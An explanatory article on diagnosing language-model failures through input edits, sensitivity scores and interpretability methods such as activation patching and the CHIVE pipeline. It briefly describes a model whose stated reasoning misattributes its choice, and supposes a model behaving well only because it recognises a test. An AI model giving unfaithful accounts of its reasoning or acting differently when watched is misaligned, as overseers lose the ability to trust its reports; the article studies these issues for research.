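# Input Manipulation and Interpretability as Tools for Understanding Why Language Models Fail

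## What does it mean to ask why a language model failed?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on such models. When one of them gets something wrong, engineers can't trace the error to a faulty line of code, because nobody wrote the rules the model follows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Finding the cause of a failure therefore takes experiments. Researchers change the input in a controlled way and check whether the failure goes away, or they examine and alter the numbers inside the model while it runs. The study of those internal numbers is called interpretability.

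Suppose a restaurant guide uses a language model to sort reviews. Each prompt (the text that goes into the model) is a review followed by "Sentiment:", and the guide records either "positive" or "negative", depending on which word the model gives a higher probability of coming next. For the review "The food was not bad", the guide records "negative".

### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which the model learned in training. The model looks up the embedding of each token in the prompt and combines it with information about the token's position. In GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, each embedding holds 768 numbers. At this stage,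 the embedding for "bad" is the same whether or not "not" comes before it.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then uses the weights to mix in information from those positions. GPT-2 small runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer. Attention is the only way "not" can affect what the model computes at "bad". The other part, the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a large table of learned numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second table. Barez and colleagues write that models often use MLPs to transform information and retrieve facts.

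Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each one adds its output to a running total at every position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. If h₀ is the embedding at some position, and aₖ and mₖ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer k, then after twelve layers the stream holds, leaving aside some rescaling,

h₁₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

The final state is the sum of separate contributions, so a researcher can ask how much each one pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The intermediate numbers at a given layer and position are called the model's activations.

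At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the gap between their logits. Researchers often measure this gap as the logit difference, which is the score of the right token minus the score of a wrong one. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gave GPT-2 short sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" and found an average logit difference of 3.73 in favour of the right name. A gap of that size makes the right name about 42 times as probable as the wrong one. The logit difference also shows small shifts that a count of right and wrong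 answers would not show, such as when an edit to the review moves the classifier halfway towards "positive" without changing its answer.

To write more than one token, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs again.

### One error or a failure mode

A wrong answer to one prompt may mean very little. If a model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, its next answer to the same prompt may be right. For this reason, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, sample 30 responses to each prompt before they try to explain anything. The error may also come from a quirk of that one prompt. An explanation should therefore address a failure mode, which is a class of inputs on which a model goes wrong in the same systematic way.

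*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes a common pattern in research, in which a simple test exposes a glaring mistake and a larger evaluation then establishes how general it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a tool for this called CheckList. The user writes a sentence template with gaps and fills them from word lists, which produces hundreds of test sentences instead of one.

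Their results include a real counterpart to the invented review classifier. On sentences such as "The food is not poor", which should be classified as positive or neutral, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 54.2% of the time in late 2019. A classifier that the team built on BERT, an early transformer language model, failed on 13.2%. But when the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the BERT classifier failed on 84.8%, even though it had scored 92.7% on a standard test set. Its failure rate depended heavily on the position of the negation, so anyone trying to explain why it "can't handle negation" would have been explaining the wrong thing.

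### Three answers to "why"

Suppose a review classifier labels "The food was not bad" negative. We can explain this failure in three ways. We can identify the property of the input that triggers it, which is a "not" in front of a negative word. We can describe the computation that produces it. Perhaps "bad" raises the logit for "negative", and attention never combines "bad" with "not". Or we can explain how training led to it. If nearly every training review containing "bad" was labeled "negative", then the rule "bad means negative" did very well on the training data, and the model had little pressure to learn anything subtler. Researchers call a rule a shortcut if it works on the training data but is not the rule the task requires.

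Separate research communities grew up around these answers. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that these communities use much the same techniques, especially changing something and measuring the effect, and differ mainly in whether they change input features, internal components or training examples.

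All of these answers can be true at once, and knowing one does not tell us the others. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may run very different computations. In the review classifier, the same trigger could cause a failure because the information about "not" never reaches "bad", or because it arrives but a stronger signal in a later layer overrides it.

Tracing a failure to the training data requires separate methods. The direct test is to remove some training examples, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Doing this example by example takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers mostly rely on approximations. Input edits and interpretability methods study the model after training. They address what triggered the failure and how the model computed its output, and can at most suggest where in the training data to look.

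### Two families of tool

An input edit is a limited change to a prompt, made to test a hypothesis about what causes a behaviour. The cleanest version uses a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under test. Input edits require only the ability to run the model, so they work on commercial systems whose internals are secret. Most interpretability methods require access to the model's activations.

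The most important distinction within interpretability is between readings, which only observe the model, and interventions, in which a researcher changes the computation and measures the effect on the output. One kind of reading is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property, such as negation, from a model's activations. Word-importance scores, which rate how much each input word contributed to an output, are also readings. To intervene, a researcher might set a component's output to zero (ablation), add a chosen direction to the activations (steering), or copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another (activation patching).

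Observing a model's activations and changing them support different claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict whether the chatbot will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the model could be driving both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have a causal effect under the conditions of the test. That does not establish that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

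Munigety's experiment on GPT-2 small illustrates how far reading a model's activations can mislead. He looked for features, meaning directions in the activations that tend to stand for one recognisable concept, and found some that responded very strongly to one name. From the activations alone, the model seemed to be using these features to choose its answer. Ablating such a feature lowered the logit difference by about 0.7, so it did contribute. Yet after he ablated fifteen of them at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of the prompts. Munigety calls a feature a "candidate" if it only correlates with a concept, and a "finding" only if altering it shifts behaviour in the predicted direction. That seems to me the right standard, and many confident claims about models would not meet it.

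### The working cycle

In practice the tools take turns. A full investigation of the review classifier might go like this, with invented results.

1. Reproduce the failure. The researcher puts "not bad" into a hundred template sentences about food, service and prices, and the classifier answers "negative" on 93 of them.
2. Form a hypothesis. Perhaps "bad" decides the answer and the "not" before it has no effect. A rival hypothesis is that "not" itself counts as a negative word.
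3. Edit the input. "The food was not good" comes out "positive", which fits the first hypothesis and tells against the rival. The researcher also discovers that "The food wasn't bad" comes out right, and this gives a useful minimal pair.
4. Look inside. A probe for negation succeeds on the activations at "bad" when the sentence has "wasn't", and fails there when it has "was not".
5. Intervene. The researcher copies the activation at "bad" from the "wasn't" run into the "was not" run, and the answer flips to "positive". Whatever the failing run lacked, the copied activation supplied it.
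6. Predict the result on new inputs. The researcher writes down in advance that "not awful" will fail and "wasn't awful" will pass, in hotel reviews as well as restaurant reviews, and then runs the test.

A good explanation should also predict new cases, because it is easy to produce one that fits only the cases it came from. Karvonen and colleagues base their whole evaluation on whether an explanation of a behaviour helps someone predict what the model will do on related inputs. In one of their cases, the model Gemma made a coding error, and the proposed explanation was that misleading parameter names had caused it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, which anyone can test.

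Researchers seldom follow the order in practice. Munigety patched activations before searching for features, because the results showed him where in the model to search. When a prediction fails, the researcher returns to the hypothesis, and a surprising reading may suggest an edit nobody had thought of.

### Where the combination came from

Both halves of the method are older than today's assistants. In 2017 and 2018, a typical language system did one job, such as answering questions about a paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added distracting sentences to the paragraphs without changing the correct answers. The average F1 score of sixteen published systems, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. Inputs designed to make a model fail are called adversarial examples, and these exposed a serious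 weakness without anyone looking inside the systems.

A year later, in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) chose which edits to try by scoring the importance of each word with a technique called integrated gradients. One system they tested answered questions about photographs. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", it correctly replied "very". According to the scores, the answer depended on a few words such as "how" and "bricks", and hardly at all on "symmetrical". So they changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and the system still replied "very".

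Researchers then began intervening on the internals of general language models, from about 2020. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. This swap is an ordinary input edit. The team then left "nurse" in the prompt and set individual neurons and attention heads to the values they had taken in the "man" run, to see how much of the change each could produce by itself. Relatively few components accounted for much of the effect.

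## What can changing the input show about the cause of a failure?

To learn from an input edit, researchers need to know how a sound model would respond to the edited prompt. Sometimes the answer should stay the same. If a model answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when a second question mark is added, the punctuation affected the answer when it shouldn't have. In other cases the answer should change, and a model that repeats its old answer has failed to account for the edit.

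### Edits that should leave the answer alone

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, wrote a program that searches for harmless-looking edits with harmful effects. It makes paraphrases by translating a sentence into Portuguese and French and then back into English. Each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x gets a score,

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

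where P(x′|x) is the probability that the round trip turns x into x′. Dividing by the probability of getting the original sentence back makes the scores comparable between sentences. The program discards paraphrases below a threshold, which the team set using human judgments of whether two sentences meant the same, and tries the rest on the system until an answer changes.

The program then turns each successful paraphrase into a search-and-replace rule and applies the rule to a whole data set. In a system that answered questions about photographs, replacing "color" with "colour" made 2.2% of the correct answers wrong, and replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun did the same to 3.9%. In a system that answered questions about paragraphs, adding a second question mark made 3% of the correct answers wrong.

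Some of these rules point to a cause in the training data. The photograph system's training questions all began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", and never with "Which". The trouble with "colour" probably comes from mostly American training text, though that is only an inference. The percentages can mislead because they count only right answers that turned wrong. If a system has low confidence in many of its answers, almost any rewording will change some of them, and some wrong answers will turn right. To conclude that British spelling makes the system worse, a researcher would have to count the changes in both directions.

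### Edits that should change the answer

A classifier that ignored the word "not" would do very well on edits that preserve the meaning. To catch it, a researcher has to change the meaning and check whether the classifier's answer changes accordingly. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) did this for ten data sets. Experts, in most cases the people who had built the data, made small changes to test items so that the right answer changed. One item pairs two photographs with the true statement that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "two" to "three", or "dogs" to "cats", makes the statement false.

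An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model's contrast consistency is the percentage of sets in which it gets every item right. The model that judged statements about photographs scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items, but its contrast consistency was only 30.1%. A classifier of film reviews did much better, scoring 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited items, with a contrast consistency of 77.8%.

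To check whether the edits had made the items harder, the researchers took four of the tests themselves, with nobody answering items they had written. On film reviews they scored 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after, so difficulty doesn't explain the classifier's drop. On a data set about working out who a pronoun refers to, their scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1, so harder questions may explain some of the model's drop.

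The consistency score can also suggest what rule a model is following. One of the models was a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser chose correctly in 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones, but it got both right in only 17.3% of the pairs. If these figures all cover the same 150 pairs, as they appear to, the parser got exactly one sentence right in about 114 pairs, or three quarters of them. Since there were two reasonable choices, this means that it chose the same attachment before and after the edit in those pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser mostly went by whether "demanded" or "talks" was more strongly associated with the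 word "with", regardless of what came next, which a plain accuracy score would hardly have suggested.

A model that fails a contrast set can't be following the right rule on those inputs. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is following the rule, because it may still fail on an edit the set doesn't include.

### Test suites

CheckList, the tool that fills sentence templates from word lists, combines both kinds of edit in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, names and the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

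- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers, like the negated sentences about food and planes.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should not affect the output, such as changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should push the output a certain way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

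Google's sentiment service changed its prediction for 20.8% of tweets when only a place name was changed. Adding a negative phrase made its rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. Neither test requires labeled tweets, because each compares the system's output before and after the edit. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts the CheckList edits to large language models.

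A failure rate from such a suite depends heavily on who wrote the tests, as well as on the model. In Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021), *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, five people working from the same written guidelines independently wrote templates for testing Microsoft's detector of offensive content. The same model's average failure rate was 20% on one person's templates and 38% on another's.

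The scoring rule also affects what counts as a failure. In the CheckList tests, a classifier built on BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." The testers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds. The failure is real, but it has an obvious cause in the training data, which contained only positive and negative labels.

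### Searching for the smallest edit

In a test suite, a person decides which properties to change, so causes that nobody thought of go untested. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) automates the search for what to change. Given a text that a classifier labels "positive", its program looks for a small edit that changes the label to "negative". The edit then serves as an explanation of why the classifier chose one label and not the other.

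The search uses a second language model as an editor. Ross and colleagues first train the editor to fill blanks in a text so that the result fits a given label. The program then blanks out the words that the classifier's output is most sensitive to, uses the editor to fill the blanks to fit the opposite label, and runs the classifier on the results. It varies how much of the text it blanks out, keeps the most promising versions, and stops as soon as the classifier's label changes.

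One review praised a war film at length and ended with the score "7/10". When the program changed the score to "4/10", the classifier switched from positive to negative, although the text was still full of praise. This suggested that the classifier relies on numerical scores. To test this, the team looked at 902 other small edits and counted which words the program removed or inserted more often than their ordinary frequency would predict. Scores such as "4/10" were high on the list of removals when the aim was a positive label, as were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" when the aim was a negative one. This was evidence that the classifier used scores as a shortcut across the data set.

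Despite the name, the edits aren't always minimal. On film reviews they changed 17% of the words on average, or around 40 words or word-pieces in a typical review. The program doesn't check whether half of its changes would have been enough, but a researcher can check this by undoing the changes one at a time. A successful edit identifies one difference that matters, and there may be others. When people edited the same reviews, only about 30% of the words they changed were ones the program had also changed, yet both sets of edits changed the classifier's prediction.

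### Explaining odd behaviour in real conversations

A classifier has a fixed list of possible outputs, so it is easy to see when an edit has changed the output. But a chatbot can go wrong in many ways, and someone has to notice strange behavior before they can investigate its cause. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues automated both tasks with a four-step system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

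1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer. This question stays fixed from here on.
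3. **Investigate.** An agent, also running on Claude, thinks of possible causes, edits the prompt to test them and collects 30 new answers for each edit. It runs 5 to 15 of these experiments, including some that could rule out its favoured explanation. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the fixed question to every answer.
4. **Verify.** A judge reads the full record and scores how well the experiments support the explanation. It also checks that each edit changed what the agent's description said it changed.

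An investigation costs about two dollars and can reveal causes that are hard to guess. One model was asked for a comic story but wrote about psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was replaced with "I love being accepted". In another case, the small model Qwen3-8B chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows in all 30 answers. In its written reasoning before each answer, the model attributed the choice to the show's fame. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

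The judge is independent only in that it took no part in the investigation. It runs on the same model as the investigating agent, so it may well have the same blind spots. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, and rely instead on the measured effect of each edit.

They turn these measurements into claims of the form "this edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drop everything in between. The "true" labels are very reliable, because an edit with no effect will hardly ever produce a 50-point change in samples of 30 answers. The "false" labels are less reliable. If an edit really lowers a rate from 65% to 35%, two samples of 30 will differ by 15 points or less about one time in nine, and the claim will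 be wrongly labelled false. They later used the claims as questions in a test of interpretability tools.

### The misread function

One of the WildChat prompts asks for an explanation of an animation script that contains this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Math.random() returns a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. For randomNum(10, 2), the code multiplies this number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Google's model Gemma-3-27B usually traced these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9.

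The agent suspected the parameter names. In most code, "max" is the largest value a function can return, but here it is only a multiplier. The table shows how many of the 30 answers had the wrong range after each edit. For most rows, the counts are converted from published percentages.

| Version of the prompt | Wrong answers out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Original names, max and min | 26 |
| Names changed to a and b | 1 |
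| Names changed to a and min | 5 |
| Names changed to max and offset | 2 |
| Names changed to multiplier and offset | 3 |
| Names changed to range and offset | 6 |
| Names changed to upper and lower | 17 |
| Original names, rest of the script removed | 28 |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each does | 22 |
| Original names, with a request to find bugs | 13 |

Renaming both parameters lowered the error rate from 26/30 to 1/30, or from 86.7% to 3.3%, a difference of 83 percentage points. Both rates come from samples, so the true difference may be larger or smaller. The usual approximation for its standard error, with n = 30 answers in each sample, is

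√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.867 × 0.133/30 + 0.033 × 0.967/30) ≈ 0.070

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70 to 97 points. This formula is unreliable when a rate is close to 0 or 1, as one of the two rates is here. Newcombe's method, which works better in such cases, gives about 62 to 92 points. By either method, the names had a very large effect.

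Changing only "max" removed 21 of the 26 errors, and changing only "min" removed 24. These add up to 45, far more than the 26 errors there were, so most of the errors depend on having both names together, and it makes little sense to attribute them to one name or the other. "Upper" and "lower", which also suggest the two ends of a range, still caused 17 errors, which supports the idea that the meaning of the names matters rather than the exact words.

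The written explanation makes one mistake, which is to list as refuted the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful. The reason given is that the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs, but that request halved the errors, from 26 to 13. The 95% interval for this change runs from about 22 to 65 points, so the request almost certainly had an effect. It may have worked by making Gemma check its arithmetic, which would fit the main explanation, but a thorough account still has to include the effect. Errors fell from 26 to 22 with the explanatory comment, with an interval from −7 to 33 points, so the comment could have had no effect or a substantial one.

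Another limitation of the fixed question is that it counts an answer with no range as free of the error. An edit could therefore lower the error rate just by making Gemma less likely to mention the range. Counting correct, incorrect and missing ranges separately would solve this.

All these answers concern one function in one script, so sampling more of them can't show that Gemma misreads parameter names in general. To show that, a researcher would have to write many functions with misleading parameter names, rename the parameters in each, and count each function, rather than each answer, as one data point.

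### Why the winning edit needs fresh samples

An agent that tries ten edits and reports the most effective one is more likely to report a chance result than an agent that tries only one. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and none of the ten edits affects it. If the agent samples 30 answers for each edit, any given edit has about a 4% chance of showing a rate of 30% or lower, or 70% or higher, and there is about a 35% chance that at least one of the ten will. The agent would then report a change of 20 points or more, with an explanation of its cause, when the change was due to chance.

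Even when the best edit has a real effect, its measured effect will tend to be too large, because chance helped it rank first. Collecting new answers to the edited prompt removes this bias. The researcher should also collect new answers to the original prompt. CHIVE compares every edit with the same 30 original answers in which the behaviour was noticed, and a behaviour is more likely to be noticed if it was unusually common in that sample by chance.

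This kind of chance variation can't produce an 83-point drop, but it can easily inflate a drop of 20 or 30 points. Karvonen and colleagues had an agent rerun each edit when building their evaluation set, and about 90% of the claims still held.

### When an edit misleads

A large, repeatable effect may still have a different cause from the one the researcher has in mind, most often because the edit changed several things at once. In one of the contrast sets, an expert turned a negative film review positive by changing what it said about the director's effort, the premise, the jokes and the film's connection with its audience. That edit can test whether a classifier follows the overall meaning, but not which words the classifier depends on. Even the randomNum edits have this problem. Changing "min" to "offset" removes a misleading name, but it also adds an accurate description of what the parameter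 does. The neutral names "a" and "b" are the better test because they remove the misleading names without adding a hint.

In long prompts, edits can change extra things by accident. Karvonen and colleagues therefore had a language model describe the difference between the original and edited prompts, without showing it the experiment's result, which could have biased the description. It flagged about 10% of the edits for changing more than one thing. In the rerun, the agent worked from a description of the edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and not from its exact wording. If an effect disappears when the same change is made in other words, the supposed cause was probably not what mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also found stories in which trivial rewordings changed the hero's name from Sarah to Anna. In such cases almost any edit will seem to have an effect, so researchers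 should also try edits of the same size that leave the supposed cause alone.

Another problem is that edits can produce unnatural text. Replacing "What" with "Which" everywhere produces sentences such as "Which is he doing?", and a wrong answer to that is little evidence of how a system handles normal questions. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore kept a rule only if at least 90% of its results preserved the meaning. Ross and colleagues measured how predictable the film reviews were to a separate language model before and after the automatic edits. The ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no change. A score like this detects garbled sentences, but people still have to judge whether the meaning is right.

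Minimal pairs can mislead even when both sentences are natural. In a common kind of test, the model doesn't write anything; the researcher supplies both sentences and checks which one the model gives a higher probability. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, used this method to test English–German translation systems for two flaws that the systems hardly ever show. One was using the vague noun "Ding" ("thing") in place of a more specific noun. The researchers took human translations, replaced a random noun with "Ding", and compared the average log-probability per token of the two versions. A small system trained to imitate a larger one gave the "Ding" version a higher score in 5.3% of the pairs, which could be misread as evidence that it has a slight tendency to use vague nouns when it translates.

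The problem is the wording around the edit. People phrase translations in ways the system never would, so the test measures its preferences on text it wouldn't produce itself. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from machine translations, the false-alarm rate fell to 1.3%. For their other implausible flaw, using the wrong grammatical case after certain prepositions, it fell from 8.8% to 0.4%. The change also affects results for real flaws. Translation systems do sometimes drop the German prefix "un-", which reverses a word's meaning. The small system preferred the faulty version in 21.7% of the pairs based on human translations, but in only 6.1% of those based on machine translations.

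Their study suggests two controls. One is to build the pairs from machine-written text. The other is to include a flaw that the model almost certainly doesn't have, to see how bad a score the test gives when nothing is wrong. It also makes sense to let the model write freely and count the errors, as CHIVE does.

Finally, researchers sometimes delete part of the input to see whether a model can still find the answer from the rest. In one common task, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, trained a classifier on the second sentence alone. It got 70.1% right, so the data must contain clues that have nothing to do with comparing the sentences. Many researchers have treated the items such a classifier gets wrong as free of these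 clues. But when Feng and colleagues added one word, the last noun of the first sentence, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the new classifier solved 15% of the supposedly hard items. With the word "camera", for example, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction; in the training data, children near cameras are often smiling.

They also built an extreme case by adding a code letter to each sentence. A with B means "follows", A with D means "neither", A with F means "contradicts", and other letters work the same way. Either letter alone leaves all three answers equally likely, so a classifier that sees only one sentence does no better than chance. A classifier that sees both can score 100% by using the letters, without understanding the sentences.

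So a failed partial-input test doesn't rule out a shortcut. To check for one, a researcher can put the missing pieces back one at a time and in combination. Edits to a full prompt also need to be tested in combination. If a review contains both "9/10" and "masterpiece", and either one is enough for a positive label, then deleting them one at a time will suggest that neither matters, so the researcher has to delete both. The partial-input method also involves training a new classifier on the shortened texts, so the result shows what a classifier could learn from the data. To find out whether an existing model has learned it, a researcher has to edit that model's inputs, for instance by replacing the first sentence with an unrelated one that ends in the same noun.

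### What edits cannot settle

For some suspected causes, nobody knows how to make a clean edit. Suppose a model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested, but never says so. The obvious experiment is to make the test more realistic and see whether the behaviour gets worse. A commenter on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the CHIVE announcement, points out that it is hard to write a realistic scenario in which the model has a chance to kill someone.

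Even if every edit is perfect, a researcher can try only a limited number of them. Two models might behave the same way on every edit tried so far and differ on the next one. Trying more edits reduces this doubt but never removes it. Feng and colleagues note that if we could write down every test a model needs to pass, we would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

A deeper limit is that changing the input can't distinguish between two models that give the same output for every possible input but fail for different reasons. Suppose two models both misread randomNum when its parameters are called max and min, but read it correctly when they are called a and b. When the first model sees max and min, it completes a familiar phrase about numbers "between min and max" without working out the range. The second works out the correct range of 2 to 11, but a stronger signal from the names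 overrides it in a later layer. Both models could make the same number of mistakes whether we renamed the parameters, added a comment, asked for bugs, or removed the rest of the script. The names would cause the failure in both, but only the second model would have the right answer in its activations.

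## Do word-importance scores point to the words that caused a failure?

A prompt of several hundred words allows far more edits than anyone could try, so researchers often edit the words with the highest importance scores first. But the many methods for calculating these scores can disagree completely. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review labelled by a BERT classifier. One common method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the review, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier's labels depended on names in the reviews couldn't tell from these scores whether that was true.

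### How researchers calculate the scores

The most direct way to score a word's importance is to delete it and measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls. Researchers call this leave-one-out. It is an input edit repeated for every word, so a 500-word prompt requires 500 extra runs.

Gradients take much less computation. A gradient is the rate at which the output would change if one of the input's numbers changed very slightly. In GPT-2 small, each word has 768 gradients, one for each number in its embedding. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model produce all of them, however long the prompt is. To get a single score for a word, a researcher might take the mean of its gradients or the square root of the sum of their squares. A common variant, gradient-times-input, multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds the results. This estimates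 how much of the output would disappear if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the gradients stayed constant.

That assumption can fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so both gradient scores are zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Something similar happens when a classifier already gives its answer a probability of 99.9%, because tiny changes to the input barely affect that probability.

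Their solution, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline x′ that carries no information, such as a sentence made up entirely of padding tokens, and runs in a straight line to the real input x. The score of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output to be explained, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, the software averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the path, then adds up the scores for all the numbers in a word's embedding. The scores for the whole input add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs on the real input and the baseline. This property is called completeness.

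LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs only the model's outputs. It hides random sets of words, often in a thousand or more versions of the text, and records the output for each version. It then fits a simple formula in which every word adds a fixed amount to the output when it is present, and that amount is the word's score. Versions closer to the original text count for more in the fit.

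### What "important" means

These methods define "important" differently, as a small example shows. Suppose a model's output is F = x₁ × x₂, where each x is 1 if its corresponding word is present and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 only when both words are present, much as a positive reading of "not bad" depends on both "not" and "bad".

With both words present and a baseline of zero, the path for integrated gradients runs through the points (α, α). The gradient of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this path, so

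IG₁ = (1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ α dα = 0.5

By symmetry, x₂ also gets 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. But deleting either word removes the whole output, not half of it.

In a second model, G = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, either word is enough, as with "9/10" and "masterpiece" in the earlier example. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, or 1 − α on the path. Its integral is again 0.5, but deleting one word no longer changes the output.

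| Score for each word, with both present | F: both words needed | G: either word is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, if all four combinations of words count equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient, or gradient-times-input | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |

These scores are all valid, but they measure different things. Integrated gradients and LIME divide the credit for an output among the words, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing only one word. Leave-one-out is therefore better for finding a single edit that would fix a failure. If two words have equal integrated-gradient scores, the researcher still has to delete each one separately, and then both together, to find out whether removing one is enough or both must go.

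Even methods that divide credit among the inputs can divide it differently. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. The Shapley method, which introduces the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages each one's contribution, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these results is "somewhat subjective".

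They also require that two models with the same output for every possible input get the same scores, even if they work differently inside. Integrated gradients meet this requirement. So a model that never works out the range of randomNum gets the same scores as one that works it out and then overrides it, provided their outputs also match on the artificial in-between inputs along the path. Although the calculation needs access to the model's internals, its result describes how the output depends on the input.

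### Choosing edits by score

Mudrakarta and colleagues, who found that a system gave the same answer about "symmetrical" and "spherical" bricks, used integrated gradients on whole data sets to find weaknesses worth testing. In the system that answered questions about photographs, generic words such as "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how" most often had the top score. Nouns often scored close to zero. If the scores were right, changing the subject of a question should have little effect on the answer. They replaced the subjects with low-scoring nouns such as "childhood" and "copyrights", and the system kept 75.6% of its originally correct answers.

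They also deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the system kept more than half of its original accuracy. But it kept 44.3% even when the questions were empty, because it could often guess the answer from the photograph. Only the difference between these two figures can be attributed to the word "color".

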